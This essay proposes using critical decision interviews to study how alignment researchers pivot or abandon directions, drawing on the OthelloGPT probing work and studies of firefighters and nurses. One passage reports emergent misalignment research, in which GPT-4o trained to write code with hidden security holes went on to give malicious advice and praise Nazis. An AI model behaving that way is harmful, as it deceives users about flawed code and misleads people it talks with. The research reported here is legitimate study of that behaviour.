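# Critical decision interviews about pivots and abandoned directions in alignment research

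## What alignment papers leave out about changes of direction

In a critical decision interview, an interviewer takes an expert back through one real, difficult event several times, using prepared questions about what the expert noticed, expected and considered at each point where they could have acted differently. With alignment researchers, the event would be a moment when someone dropped a method, changed a study's question or decided to believe a surprising result.

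Alignment research tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* briefly defines it. Much of it consists of experiments on language models and smaller networks that are easier to analyze. Researchers report these experiments in papers and forum posts, which present a finding and the evidence for it. Far fewer explain how the team came to study that question.

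OthelloGPT is a good example. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained this network to predict legal moves in Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's black and white discs. They gave it only lists of earlier moves, never the board or the rules. To test whether it tracked the board anyway, they trained probes, small classifiers that used the network's activations (its internal numbers) to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The simplest kind, a linear probe, can only compute weighted sums of activations, so when it works, the information must be present in a fairly simple form. Linear probes did badly and more complex ones did well, so Li and colleagues concluded that the network stored the board in a non-linear way.

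Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the network represented a closely related version of the board linearly after all. With the labels black, white and empty, a linear probe reached at most 75% accuracy, compared with 98.7% for the best non-linear probe. When they relabelled each disc as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, a linear probe reached 99.6%. They could also edit the network's representation of the board by adding the probe's directions to the network's activations. This reduced the average number of errors, measured against the legal moves on the altered board, from 2.7 to 0.10, about as low as with the older, more laborious editing method. They call the relabelling "our key insight".

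Nanda has described how that insight came about. The core results took some 20 hours over two and a half days. Early attempts to see which layers mattered gave a rough picture and then stalled. Nanda also missed a clue, which was that some attention heads (the parts of the network that draw on earlier moves) attended only to every other move. Nanda then copied activations between two games that differed only in their last move. This pointed to one neuron, which by itself restored about three-quarters of the effect being studied, and Nanda dropped the wider search to work on it. The neuron's behaviour made sense once Nanda flipped the colours on alternate moves. Soon afterwards, it occurred to Nanda that linear probes had failed because their labels didn't account for whose turn it was. Checking more neurons first would have been more careful, but Nanda trained a new probe straight away, at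 a guessed layer, partly because the idea would matter a great deal if true and partly because it was already time to be at work.

The paper's introduction and its section on probing contain none of this. The attention heads, an early clue that went unnoticed, appear only in a later section as additional support for the claim. This order is fine for a reader who only wants to know whether the claim is true, but the paper gives very little information about what made Nanda change plan or what the alternatives were.

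The Othello work belongs to interpretability, the part of alignment research that tries to work out what goes on inside a network and does not stop at its outputs. Another of its tools is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train to rewrite the first one's activations as a few active features, in the hope that each feature stands for something a person can name. (Google DeepMind's interpretability team worked on these for some time and then gave them lower priority.)

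A model organism, a term from biology, is a model that researchers deliberately give a problematic trait in order to study it. Owain Evans, who directs the nonprofit Truthful AI, describes one in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. Evans's team trained GPT-4o to write code with security holes without telling the user about them. The model went on to give malicious advice and praise Nazis in conversations unrelated to code, an effect now called emergent misalignment. Training on the same data without the security holes did not have this effect.

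### An argument and not a history

The complaint that papers hide how research happens is old. In a BBC talk, *Is the scientific paper a fraud?*, the biologist Peter Medawar (1964) argued that it is, because it misrepresents the thinking behind the research. He did not object to the facts in papers or to how scientists interpret them. In the traditional format, authors present facts in the results section as if they had expected nothing, then pretend to consider in the discussion whether the facts mean anything.

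Medawar thought this format reflected a theory of discovery, which he attributed to John Stuart Mill, that general truths emerge from collecting unprejudiced observations. He objected that nobody observes without prejudice, that having an idea and testing it are separate acts of mind, and that particular cases cannot yield with certainty a generalisation that contains more than they do. Experimental work starts from an expectation, which determines which observations are relevant and which methods a scientist rejects. Medawar admitted to some exaggeration, and proposed putting the discussion at the beginning of the paper.

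Machine-learning papers now mostly follow the order Medawar recommended. Nanda and colleagues, for example, state their idea in the introduction and then give the evidence, but they don't describe how they reached the idea. The expectation stated at the start of a modern paper is the one the team finished with, which may have little to do with the one they started with. Medawar's account suggests why reordering the sections cannot supply this history. In his view, hypotheses come from psychological processes, not logical ones, so no arrangement of the argument will show how they arose. Fittingly, his talk opened a series of "scientific case-histories" in which later speakers were to test its hypothesis.

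Practical pressures have the same effect, most obviously limited space. Nanda (2025), in *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, tells researchers to reduce a project to between one and three claims, because readers will rarely take away more than a few sentences. Projects usually end with side investigations, unresolved questions and a good deal of tacit knowledge, which are either cut or put in an appendix that few people read. Nanda describes his own paper on grokking (a network's sudden, late switch from memorising examples to handling new ones) as closer to two papers squeezed into one page limit. The writing advice is sound, because a paper that narrated every wrong turn would be unreadable.

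Nanda does want researchers to track one part of a project's history: which results came before they formulated a claim and which came after. A prediction made in advance is stronger evidence, though it doesn't guarantee that the claim is right. In a study of a toy network, Nanda worked out the algorithm it would follow before seeing the key evidence and felt very confident, but later learned from follow-up work that a different explanation was right.

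Difficulty getting credit is another reason papers leave out changes of direction. Nanda thinks well-made negative results and failed replications are valuable and suspects that many reviewers disagree. Ball takes up Medawar's question in *Why science needs to talk about failure* and complains more broadly that research culture rewards only success. Such reviewers are partly right, though. A method can fail because it is bad or because the people trying it were unskilled or unlucky, and a reader who cannot tell which learns little. This difficulty most affects abandonment, where a team stops work on a direction and carries nothing forward. A pivot, which changes the question, method or goal while the work goes on, can still end in a paper.

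Speed matters more in alignment than in most fields because many alignment researchers think they are short of time. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects human-level AI to take off within two years may see no sense in spending time on writing. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a nonprofit, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months. Much work therefore appears only or first on the forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where the looser format leaves more room to describe how a project went.

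Companies' internal review of papers may also affect what gets published. An anonymous former OpenAI employee told the publication Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through drafts, and that the prospect of not getting clearance affects which projects people take on at all. If this single account is right, some directions are abandoned before anyone writes a paper that could record the reasons.

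### Much advice, few accounts of particular moments

Alignment researchers do write about their own judgment, usually calling it research taste. The AI Alignment Forum's *Research Taste* page defines this as the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry, and collects posts on the subject. These include Paul Christiano on research methodology, Mark Xu on doing theory, and an interview in which Ethan Perez of Anthropic explains how to select projects. Perez argues for working backwards from a goal, and also for finding an existing agenda that too few people are pursuing and executing it well.

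The fullest treatment is probably Neel Nanda's four-post sequence *How I Think About My Research Process*, which defines research taste broadly enough to cover any decision in a project that has no obvious right answer, such as which anomaly to chase or which experiment will be conclusive. Nanda argues that people acquire taste slowly because it can take months to learn whether a project was a good choice, and recommends writing down predictions, keeping a log and reviewing what happened. The methodology part of an earlier interview, The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, also discusses modes of research: confirming an idea, trying to break it, or getting familiar with the system. Outside alignment proper, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, in *How to win a best paper award*, ranks good taste in problems above every other skill for high-impact research.

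This material is useful, but nearly all of it is general. It condenses many projects into heuristics, rules of thumb that link what a person notices to what they should do. Nanda followed one of these in the Othello project, "Pursue the idea that would be big if true", but the rule can't convey the cue, which is what he saw on the screen that made this idea look big and not merely odd. The progress updates that some interpretability groups post between papers come closer, since a team may explain there why it is stopping a line of work. But they still give the team's rationale, the reason it offers after it has decided.

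Some accounts describe particular moments. Nanda points newer researchers to the Othello write-up, and to streams of research in progress, as examples of what early exploration looks like. In *Finding Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley describes how the team found that result. The experiment came from a backlog of failed ones and had low priority. It tested whether a model trained to write insecure code could tell that it was doing so. While trying the model out, Betley also asked how aligned it was with human values, and was surprised that it rated itself much lower than the original model had. A colleague, Anna Sztyber, suggested checking whether the model really was misaligned, and some questions later it gave a clearly misaligned answer. Betley also lists points where the team could have missed the result. For instance, they might have published their previous paper without running more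 experiments. And the model gives a misaligned answer to the question they eventually settled on only about 5% of the time, so a few unlucky samples might have shown nothing.

The best public account of an abandoned direction may be *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, in which Shlegeris and Greenblatt discuss how their organisation lost faith in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour through its internal parts. Late in 2022 they had a way to score how good an explanation was, and the explanations people had offered over the years scored poorly. Greenblatt had also been studying how very small language models choose between "is" and "was" as the next word. He found many overlapping rules of thumb with no simple description, and most of that work was never published. Shlegeris remembers walking around an empty classroom in about December, during a week's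 break in a training bootcamp, wondering whether any of it was worth the effort. Greenblatt remembers them both being much more pessimistic even before the bootcamp started.

A paper would have no place for that classroom, which people can describe when they talk about one episode. But they tell only what occurs to them. Nanda does not recall exactly where the idea of flipping the colours came from, and Betley does not know why the question about human values came up in an experiment about code. A blog post leaves such gaps unfilled, whereas an interviewer could ask what the model had just answered or what Betley was expecting to see next. Nobody seems to have asked so far, though there may be nothing to recover, and a respondent under pressure may invent something.

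### Interviews with alignment researchers so far

Interviewers have talked to alignment researchers, but mostly about things other than changes of direction. When 80,000 Hours interviewed Evans about emergent misalignment, it asked about the phenomenon itself, such as whether anyone had predicted it, why stronger models showed it more, and how it might happen by accident. Evans mentioned a small survey in which the team asked people to guess the outcome without telling them there was a surprising result, and the respondents did not expect it. The survey is good evidence that the finding was surprising, but it doesn't show how the team came to trust it.

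The nearest thing to a study of how alignment researchers work came from Conjecture, an AI safety company whose epistemology team wanted to speed the field up. Conjecture's *Methodological Therapy* (2022) grew out of the team's interviews with a handful of researchers, among them John Wentworth, Vanessa Kosoy and Evan Hubinger, about their bottlenecks and how they spent their time. The activities that interviewees most often called demanding were running experiments, formalising intuitions, fitting scattered insights into one frame and proving theorems. Adam Shimi, who wrote the post, suspected that the problem was "cached methodologies", unnoticed habits about how research should go, rather than a need for help doing these things faster. Shimi proposed to identify these habits and compare them with how past scientists had reached similar goals. One commenter objected that Shimi's historical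 examples, meant to show that the demanding activities were dispensable, each relied on at least one of them.

Another commenter suggested interviewing a few carefully chosen researchers outside alignment to find out how people get the same results without using a given method. Shimi had not thought of this and stayed open to it, but expected it to be less efficient in many ways than working from the history and philosophy of science, where one can generally judge in hindsight whether a methodology succeeded. That view is reasonable for finding better methods, which was Shimi's purpose, but weaker for learning what someone noticed before changing course. Historians depend on what scientists wrote down, and if Medawar was right, the published part of that record is misleading on this point. Notebooks and letters help where they survive, but a living researcher can also answer follow-up questions.

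Conjecture interviewed researchers about what they find hard in general, but did not walk anyone through a specific decision. Web searches in December 2026 found no published critical decision study of alignment researchers. A company or nonprofit may have run such interviews privately, which a search would not find.

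## How a critical decision interview works

The critical decision method grew out of research on aircrews during the Second World War. The psychologist John Flanagan, who was working to improve flight training, bombing missions and combat leadership for the US Army Air Forces, asked trainees and veterans to describe exactly what they had done, successfully and unsuccessfully, in a given activity. He published the procedure in 1954 as the critical incident technique. According to *The Critical-Incident Technique in Job Behavior Research*, by Stitt-Gohdes, Lambrecht and Redmann, an interviewer collects true stories and asks what led up to each event, what the person did, why it worked or failed, and whether the consequences were under the person's control. The researcher then sorts the stories into themes that show what a job requires.

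In the 1980s Gary Klein's company adapted this to study how people decide when they have almost no time. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 fire ground commanders, the officers who direct crews and equipment at a fire. They averaged 23 years of experience. Each described one difficult, non-routine incident, usually from the past year. The team also rode along on some calls, but serious fires were too rare to justify keeping observers on standby.

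The interviews yielded 156 decision points, moments when the commander could have acted differently. Klein and colleagues found signs in fewer than 12% of them that the commander had compared two or more options at once, let alone scored them all and chosen the best, as decision theory recommends. In over 80%, the commander recognised the type of situation and took the usual action for it, which Klein and colleagues called recognition-primed decision making. A commander deciding this way may consider several options, but one at a time. One officer who had to lift an unconscious woman from an overpass saw that the usual harness wouldn't work, rejected a second standard device, then pictured using a ladder belt and went ahead.

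The commanders rarely felt that they had chosen anything. They thought they had done what the situation called for, so the interviewers had to work out the alternatives themselves, largely by inference, as Klein and colleagues admit. An alignment researcher who says that dropping a method was obvious would pose the same difficulty. To guard against finding what it was looking for, the team asked first about rules, calculation and comparison, and considered other descriptions only when an officer could not explain the decision in those terms. That makes the 80% figure more believable, although the same team wrote the questions and interpreted the answers.

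The method is usually cited to a 1989 journal paper by Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor. *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988), a longer report written for the US Army, sets out the questions in detail and explains why the incident has to be unusual. Experts handle routine cases automatically and have little to say about them. In a completely new situation, they are novices like anyone else. The useful cases lie in between, where experience was necessary but only just sufficient.

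### Four sweeps over one event

A session takes up to two hours and covers the same event in four passes, called sweeps. The interviewer prepares by learning the field's terms and working routines. Brown, Power and Gore (2024), in *Cognitive Task Analysis*, recommend becoming a "quasi-expert", since people talk more freely about their thinking to someone who can follow it. For alignment research, that probably means being able to read the team's papers and plots without help.

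In the first sweep, the interviewer and the expert agree on an event, and the expert tells it from beginning to end. Brown and colleagues required that the expert had made the decisions and that those decisions had affected the outcome. Klein and MacGregor looked for recent events, usually from the past three months, that someone with less experience might have handled badly. The interviewer mostly listens, stepping in only if the expert wanders off the subject. This preserves the expert's own emphasis, and Klein and MacGregor found that it made officers more cooperative because they were talking to a listener rather than an interrogator. Afterwards the interviewer asks whether anything relevant happened before the story began or after it ended.

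Militello (2026), in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, reports that finding the right event is a particular problem for new interviewers. One mistake is to give the expert too much freedom to choose. Klein and MacGregor like that the method lets people tell the stories they are proudest of, but their report also warns that vivid events come to mind most easily. A researcher who is free to choose might well describe a change of direction that turned out very well. The fireground interview guide allowed for this by letting the team select the incident in advance, and a study of alignment research could do the same with known cases.

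The second sweep establishes what happened and in what order. The interviewer warns the expert that the notes probably contain mistakes, asks for corrections, and then retells the story from the notes in the expert's own vocabulary. Then they draw a timeline together and mark the decision points on it. In one study that Brown and colleagues describe, the interviewer asked emergency commanders to imagine a Hollywood film of the incident and name its key scenes. Sticky notes are useful for the timeline because the expert can move them around. According to the fireground guide, the order of events mattered more than clock times. The guide also suggested checking details against written incident reports where these existed.

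Interviewers often get impatient and start on detailed questions before they have a timeline, as Militello has seen, and this can produce a jumbled account. The risk is greater with a research project than with a fire, because the story covers months and it is easy to confuse what the team knew in March with what it found out in June. Interviewers also do harm when they retell the story in their own words, because a distinction that mattered to the expert may disappear.

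In the third sweep, deepening, the interviewer returns to each decision point with prepared questions, called probe questions. This is the longest part of the work and the reason for doing the other parts carefully. The interviewer can skip questions on the list and add others that the story suggests. Someone who reads out the list like a form will miss remarks that deserve a follow-up.

Klein and MacGregor warn, in discussing think-aloud studies, that "why" questions encourage people to elaborate on their reasoning in ways unrelated to what they were thinking. Yet the sample questions in Brown and colleagues' guide begin by asking for the main reasons behind a decision. It seems safer to ask first what the expert was looking at and what they expected to happen next, and to ask for reasons later.

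In the fourth sweep, the interviewer asks "what if" questions. In a study of hospital consultants who had referred patients to intensive care, interviewers asked how a novice might have behaved differently, what the consultants would change with hindsight, and what advice they would give someone facing a similar case. The consultants often drew on mistakes they had seen junior doctors make. Such answers show how far an expert's judgment extends beyond the one case. But if the interviewer doesn't separate options that first occur to the expert in this sweep from those the expert considered at the time, the record of the first three sweeps will be corrupted.

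### What the probe questions ask about

Klein and MacGregor list eight types of probe question, and one of their incidents illustrates what each can reveal. Eighteen months before the interview, a fire chief heard a dispatcher report a tractor-trailer accident during the morning rush hour. As he drove there, he saw a huge column of black smoke away from the reported address. He followed it and found an overturned tanker burning on a motorway ramp, with a second tanker about fifty feet behind it. He helped move the injured driver away and learned from him that the truck carried a full load of jet fuel.

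The chief corrected the address by radio and called for a rescue unit, police to stop the traffic, and foam. When the first crews arrived, he held them back until they had set up protective streams of water. Once two foam units were at work, he felt the situation was more or less under control. Then a storm sewer behind him exploded into flame. He called another alarm and put the next chief to arrive in charge of the sewers. The questions in the table below are illustrations, and the right-hand column gives what the published account contains.

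| Type | A question to the chief | What his account offers |
|---|---|---|
| Options | What else could you have done when the first crews arrived? | He could have sent them straight at the fire, and chose to wait for the protective streams |
| Cues | What told you how bad it was? | The smoke in the wrong place; a tank torn lengthwise, which he thought less likely to explode than one split in half; flames going straight up |
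| Causal factors | What could have made it worse? | Heat reaching the saddle tanks or other pockets of fuel |
| Goal shifts | When did your aims change? | When the sewer exploded, showing that burning fuel had escaped from the scene he was managing |
| Analogues | What earlier fire did this remind you of? | Nothing close, since he had never fought a tanker fire |
| Errors | Did you misjudge anything? | He admits to no mistake, though the sewer is an obvious place to ask |
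| Hypotheticals | What if the tank had split in half? | A greater danger of explosion, by his own reasoning |
| Desired data | What did you wish you had known? | He doesn't say, but the dispatcher gave him the wrong place and nothing about the cargo |

Of these question types, Klein and MacGregor think questions about errors bring out the most forms of knowledge, four of their five. Unfortunately, people may be least willing to answer them. Questions about analogues can also reveal a lot when the person has one in mind. Another commander ordered a crowd back because he remembered a billboard that crashed into the street after its supports burned away. Asking what he saw at the fire would not have uncovered that memory.

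The chief's account also shows how much an unprompted story leaves out. Nothing in it indicates whether he thought about drains before the explosion, and only a further question could settle this. If he did, his calm about the foam needs explaining. Otherwise, the sewer is the kind of thing a less experienced officer ought to hear about.

### Cue, heuristic, rationale and stated policy

An expert's answer usually contains several different kinds of statement, and most of the value of the interview depends on separating them.

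A cue is something a person noticed at the time that changed how they understood the situation. One cue for the chief was smoke rising from the wrong part of the motorway. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that links cues to an action, here something like "go where the smoke is and ignore the address". Like many people, he acted on the rule without stating it, so the interviewer has to propose it and see whether he agrees.

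A rationale is the reason a person gives afterwards for a decision, which may or may not be the reason they made it. A stated policy is what a person or organisation claims to do in general. One paramedic interviewed in Harenčárová's *Structured Analysis of Critical Decision Method Data* explained a delay by saying that "we always wait until the helicopter is safely away". That may be true, and it may account for the delay that day, but it describes a general procedure, not what the paramedic saw or thought.

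Suppose an alignment researcher explains why a team gave up on a training method: "We drop anything that can't beat a simple baseline. The curve had that wobble in it again, and when I see the wobble I stop, because the whole approach was never going to scale." The first sentence is a stated policy. The wobble is a cue, and stopping when it appears is a heuristic. The remark about scale is a rationale, and it is suspect because the researcher may have learned about the scaling problem only after stopping.

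An interviewer can separate the cue, the heuristic and the policy with plain questions. When did the wobble first appear, and on which plot? What had happened the last time? Has the team ever kept going with a method that lost to the baseline? The last question checks the policy against what the team has done, and may well show that the team makes exceptions, in which case something else decided the matter. The cue and the heuristic are the parts another researcher could use, but people tend to leave them out because they sound trivial or nobody asked.

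### From transcript to table

Klein and MacGregor describe several ways to write up an interview. The simplest is a critical cue inventory, a list of all the cues the expert used to judge the situation. Their team made one from interviews with paramedics who could recognise heart attack victims before the standard symptoms appeared, and it became the basis for a training video. They found cues hardest to obtain when experts decided by recognition, because the experts were barely aware of them, and easier when there had been time to deliberate. Cues should therefore be comparatively easy to obtain for research decisions.

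A situation assessment record tracks how the expert's understanding changed. It starts with the first set of cues and goals and lists the decisions that depended on them. It then marks each change as an elaboration, which makes the existing goals more specific, or a shift, which replaces them. At the tanker fire, learning that the load was jet fuel was an elaboration. The sewer explosion is harder to classify, because the chief kept his original goal and passed the new one to a colleague. The same difficulty could arise in a research project, for instance when a team keeps its main experiment and hands a strange side result to one member.

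The third product is a table with a row for each decision. Harenčárová's version has columns for the cues, the assessment of the situation, the action or decision, the reason and the goal. In her worked example, two paramedics went to a retirement home where a man was choking and turning blue. They removed an obstruction from his throat and he began to breathe again. For a later decision, the cues were his normal colour, independent breathing and stable heart rhythm, and the assessment was that he had stabilised. The paramedics decided to drive him to hospital themselves. Their reasons were that he no longer needed resuscitation and that a doctor would have taken at least ten minutes to arrive, by which time they could be at the hospital. Their goal was to get him there as soon as possible.

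Many cells in that table are empty because the paramedics did not report an assessment or a reason at every step. Leaving them empty is right, because an analyst who filled them with guesses about what the paramedics were thinking would be adding their own rationale.

Wong (2003), in *Critical Decision Method data analysis*, points out that the two main publications on the method do not explain well how to analyze the interview transcripts, and offers two approaches. The structured approach suits researchers who already know their categories. They chart the decisions in order, summarize the incident, build the decision table, pick out the items of interest and compare these across incidents. The other approach, emergent themes analysis, draws the categories from the transcripts, so that the analyst's expectations do not hide something important.

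Harenčárová used the structured approach on interviews with nine paramedics because she was testing an existing theory about how people cope with uncertainty. The work is slow, since a two-hour interview produces 20 to 30 pages in which the same moment appears several times, out of order. She also found it hard to separate decisions from actions, since every action presumably follows some decision, and she put both in one column. There is no established theory of why alignment researchers change direction, so Wong's open-ended approach looks like the better start. The structured approach could follow once some categories have held up.

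### Does it find knowledge that nobody had written down?

The best evidence comes from nurses in neonatal intensive care, who sometimes sense that a premature baby is in trouble before they can say why. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter published the best-known study in 1993. According to Grantome, the plan for the grant behind it was to interview highly proficient nurses, summarise how they decide in a profile, and have both experienced and novice nurses evaluate the result.

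According to Militello's review of this work, a separate group of nurses judged the findings accurate, useful and specific. The findings also included parts of nursing expertise that existing training materials did not cover. *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995), a later study in the same kind of ward, examined necrotizing enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel disease of newborns. It also obtained knowledge missing from nursing texts of the time, including experienced nurses' problem-solving strategies and a framework for thinking about the disease.

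These results are encouraging but limited. Militello joined Klein's company in 1991, and the method's developers ran much of the early research themselves. The nursing literature is also small. *The Critical Decision Method in Uncovering the Cognitive Work of Nursing*, a review, found 11 articles reporting eight separate studies, five of them about the cues and factors nurses use. A cue can also be absent from the textbooks because it is wrong. Agreement from other nurses helps, but they may share the same mistaken belief, so someone still has to test whether the cue predicts anything.

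A study of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, gives a clearer example of an unwritten cue. The team interviewed 14 physicians at a children's hospital, from interns to senior faculty, about 23 real cases. One important sign was capillary refill, or how quickly colour returns after someone presses on the skin. Every physician is taught to check it, but the interviews showed that they did so in different ways and that it took judgment. Simulator training had usually left out some of the cues the experts relied on because a mannequin can't easily display them. The hospital responded by packing the mannequin's hands and feet in ice before a session so that trainees could feel cold limbs.

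Alignment research has no standard textbooks to compare interviews against, but each project has its own papers, posts and progress updates. A study could count the cues in an interview and check how many appear anywhere in that material. This would show how much the written record omits, though not whether the cues were good ones. So far, the evidence for these omissions is a handful of examples, such as Nanda's account of the Othello work.

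### The nearest uses to research work

Training language models is very different from firefighting or nursing, but Klein and MacGregor's team also interviewed people who work at desks, and had to change the questions for them. With data analysts, the team first established the overall procedure the analysts followed, then asked about conceptual patterns and typical cases. They had little interest in what the analysts saw or heard. The project's sponsor had been considering an expert system, a program meant to reproduce the analysts' judgment, but dropped the idea after reading short case studies of how the analysts worked.

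In a study of design engineers, one decision point was how often a computer should refresh a display. No lives depended on the answer, and the engineer presumably had time to think. For another project, the team needed to know how experts judge whether a structure would survive a blast. Part of that skill was perceptual, because it involved reading traces of recorded data. This may be the closest of their examples to interpretability research, which depends heavily on someone noticing that a plot looks odd.

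Debugging is also a close comparison. A Bell Labs paper, *A Knowledge Elicitation Techniques for Educational Development*, describes how the method was used to study programmers who are expert at debugging complex systems, and critiques the method. Klein co-wrote a related conference paper, *Knowledge Elicitation for Software Engineering Expertise* (Weitzenfeld, Riedl and colleagues, 1991). Other researchers have since used critical decision interviews with software designers and intelligence analysts.

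A programmer tracking down a bug and an alignment researcher with a surprising result both have a symptom, a few possible causes and limited time, and both have to decide whether to keep looking in the same place. But a bug normally has a definite cause, and once the programmer fixes it, it's clear which hunches were right. A team that abandons a research direction may never find out whether another month would have produced a useful result, so its members can't check their cues in the same way.

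The software studies also discuss who should ask the questions. In a 1990 paper that Harenčárová quotes, Weitzenfeld and co-authors recommended the method for fields "where the researchers are relatively naive". Brown and colleagues want the interviewer to know the field fairly well. An outsider will ask about things that every insider takes for granted, but may not realise that a result was surprising. Pairing an outsider with an insider would be a sensible compromise, though it would take more time.

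### How it differs from other ways of asking

The critical decision interview descends from the critical incident technique, which is mainly about behaviour. A critical incident interviewer asks what someone did that was effective or ineffective, and assumes that the person telling the story can judge which it was. A critical decision interviewer asks about an incident to learn how the person was thinking, and doesn't need to settle whether the choice was correct. This suits abandoned research directions, where nobody may know whether stopping was right. Brown and colleagues also argue that a precise record of what happened isn't the aim. But a study of why researchers changed course needs an accurate record, because a cue that somebody only imagined afterwards cannot explain the decision.

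Applied cognitive task analysis is a shorter, related method that Militello and colleagues developed for the US Navy, whose instructors had no time for long training in interviewing. It has three parts, which people can use separately. In the first, the expert breaks a task into three to six steps and says which are mentally difficult. The second asks for brief examples of particular skills, such as noticing an anomaly or improvising. The third uses a simulated incident instead of a remembered one. Graduate students who had attended a six-hour workshop could use these methods to get relevant and accurate material from firefighters and naval technicians. For learning what alignment researchers find difficult in general, this would be quicker and probably good enough, but it would not explain why a team stopped a particular project when it did.

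Thinking aloud has the advantage that people report their thoughts as they have them, so they have no chance to forget. Klein and MacGregor gave it up because nobody can schedule a non-routine emergency, and people dealing with one are usually unwilling to provide a commentary. These obstacles are lower in research. Nanda has streamed research in progress, which is a form of thinking aloud, and such a recording will catch any change of direction that happens during it. Most changes won't happen then, though. Many presumably happen in a meeting, on a walk, or gradually over several weeks.

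A podcast is the easiest format to confuse with a critical decision interview, since both involve two people talking at length about the past. When Shlegeris and Greenblatt discussed how their organisation lost faith in mechanistic interpretability, they were talking to an audience and to each other, and could move on whenever a topic ran out. They disagreed about when their doubts began, and on a podcast that can pass without comment. In a critical decision interview, the disagreement would come up in the second sweep. The interviewer would stop, go back to the timeline and ask each of them separately what they had seen by then that made them doubt mechanistic interpretability.

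## What counts as a decision in a research project

When an interviewer builds a timeline of a fire, the commander's orders show roughly where the decision points are. Research projects have few orders, and researchers use the same words for very different events. "We moved on from that" could mean that the team changed its method, handed the work to an intern or stopped working on it. The interviewer has to find out which of these happened before asking about the reasons.

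### Pivot, abandonment, reframing and deprioritising

In a pivot, work continues with a new question, method or goal. In *LitPivot*, Kambhamettu, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) describe several pivots of their own, in which each version of the project grew out of the one before. They set out to build a system for catching invented content in AI-generated audio. A literature search turned up only one other group interested in the problem, so they switched to text. A second search showed that many people were already working on text, so they narrowed the project to helping readers follow the citations in AI answers to scientific questions. They ended up with a tool for researchers who want to check a new idea against earlier work.

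Researchers abandon a direction when they end the work and carry nothing forward. If they use its data, code or findings to pursue a related question, that is a pivot. General lessons don't count as carrying something forward, because nearly everyone learns something from a failed project.

In a reframing, the team keeps its experiments and changes what it says they show. Suppose researchers train a linear probe to detect when a model is lying, then discover that it responds to memorised sentences whether or not they are true. Publishing the same experiments as evidence about memorisation would be a reframing, while collecting new data to build a better lie detector would be a pivot, because the method changes. A team might do both, in which case the interviewer should mark two decision points.

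Deprioritising means giving a direction fewer people, less time or less computing power without ending it. The word is convenient because nobody has to admit that the work is over. By one test, a team has abandoned a direction if nobody has worked on it for six months and nobody can name an event that would restart it. Six months is arbitrary, but a study could choose a period in advance and apply it to every case.

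None of these definitions sets a minimum size for a change. Nanda's switch from a broad search to a single neuron was a change of method within a two-and-a-half-day project. Kambhamettu and colleagues watched five researchers develop unfinished ideas. Two changed their idea during 15 minutes with ordinary search tools, and all five did in the next 15 minutes, with a tool that critiqued their ideas using the literature. If every such revision is a pivot, a researcher can make several in an afternoon. An incident worth a two-hour interview should probably have changed what at least one person worked on for several weeks. Smaller changes can still be decision points within it.

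### Cases that strain the definitions

Some projects end without anyone deciding to end them. Someone takes on a second project, the meetings become less frequent, and eventually nobody adds anything to the shared document. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026), a study of why organisations give up on AI systems, defines abandonment as an organisation's decision to stop building or using a system. That definition would exclude a project that faded. For research projects, it seems better to use "abandonment" for what happened to the work and to ask separately whether anyone decided to stop.

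When a project faded out, the interviewer can find the date of the last experiment and ask what each person did the following week. Some may have had a choice without recognising it. Klein's fire commanders also denied having decided anything, but they had given an order at a known moment. A project that faded out may have no such moment, and the interviewer should then record that there was no decision point, since pressing for one could persuade people that they had made a decision at a particular time.

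When a manager ends a project, the manager is the person to interview about that decision, because the researcher can only report the manager's reasons secondhand. But the researcher may have faced a decision of their own a little earlier, such as which results to show the manager or whether to argue for another month.

Funding is harder to classify. Chappidi and Singh reviewed academic papers, journalism and industry reports and sorted the reasons for giving up into six groups: ethical concerns, legal worries, technical difficulties, limited resources, weak support from leaders and changed priorities. They expect several causes to overlap in most cases. If the money ran out and the team had no alternative, there was no decision point, and the case reveals little about anyone's judgment. Often, though, the team could have shrunk the project or applied elsewhere, and a researcher who already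 had doubts may not have applied. The interviewer could ask what plans the team had for the following month when it learned about the funding.

A rival's release leaves more room for choice, though it may seem to end a project in the same way. In one project that Kambhamettu and colleagues examined, the team was trying to identify relations between individual claims, such as contradictions. One member shared a paper suggesting that others had largely solved this, but that it was still hard to relate broad summaries to the detailed claims beneath them. The team moved to that problem. This counts as a decision, with the paper as its cue, because the team could also have stopped, or continued in the belief that its own method was better.

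An idea that nobody started is not an abandoned direction, because there was no work to stop. Chappidi and Singh call the equivalent for AI systems "non-development". But seriously considering an idea and rejecting it is still a decision, and researchers probably do this far more often than they cancel projects. Rejected ideas leave few traces. A study could include those that appear in a dated proposal or message, so the interviewer can confirm that the idea existed at the time.

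### How research differs from a fire

The method's developers have also used it on slower, shared decisions, though still at fires. *Distributed Decision Making in Wildland Firefighting* (Taynor, Klein and Thordsen, 1990) reports on two observers who lived for eight days among the teams managing some 20 forest fires, which took 4,000 people to fight. The researchers interviewed 17 senior firefighters about 110 decision points, some at the scene and some three and five months later. The median decision took between five minutes and an hour, compared with one minute in the earlier study of city fires. The commanders could seldom see the whole fire, and at 88% of the decision points they relied on something another person had told them.

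Taynor and colleagues separated functional decisions, which concerned the commander's own job, from organisational ones, which depended on the goals and reactions of people outside the commander's control. Where to dig a fire line was a functional decision. When a more qualified team took over the largest fire, the area commander made an organisational decision to send the displaced team to another fire nearby, partly so that its members would not go home with hurt feelings. Functional decisions made up 72% of the total.

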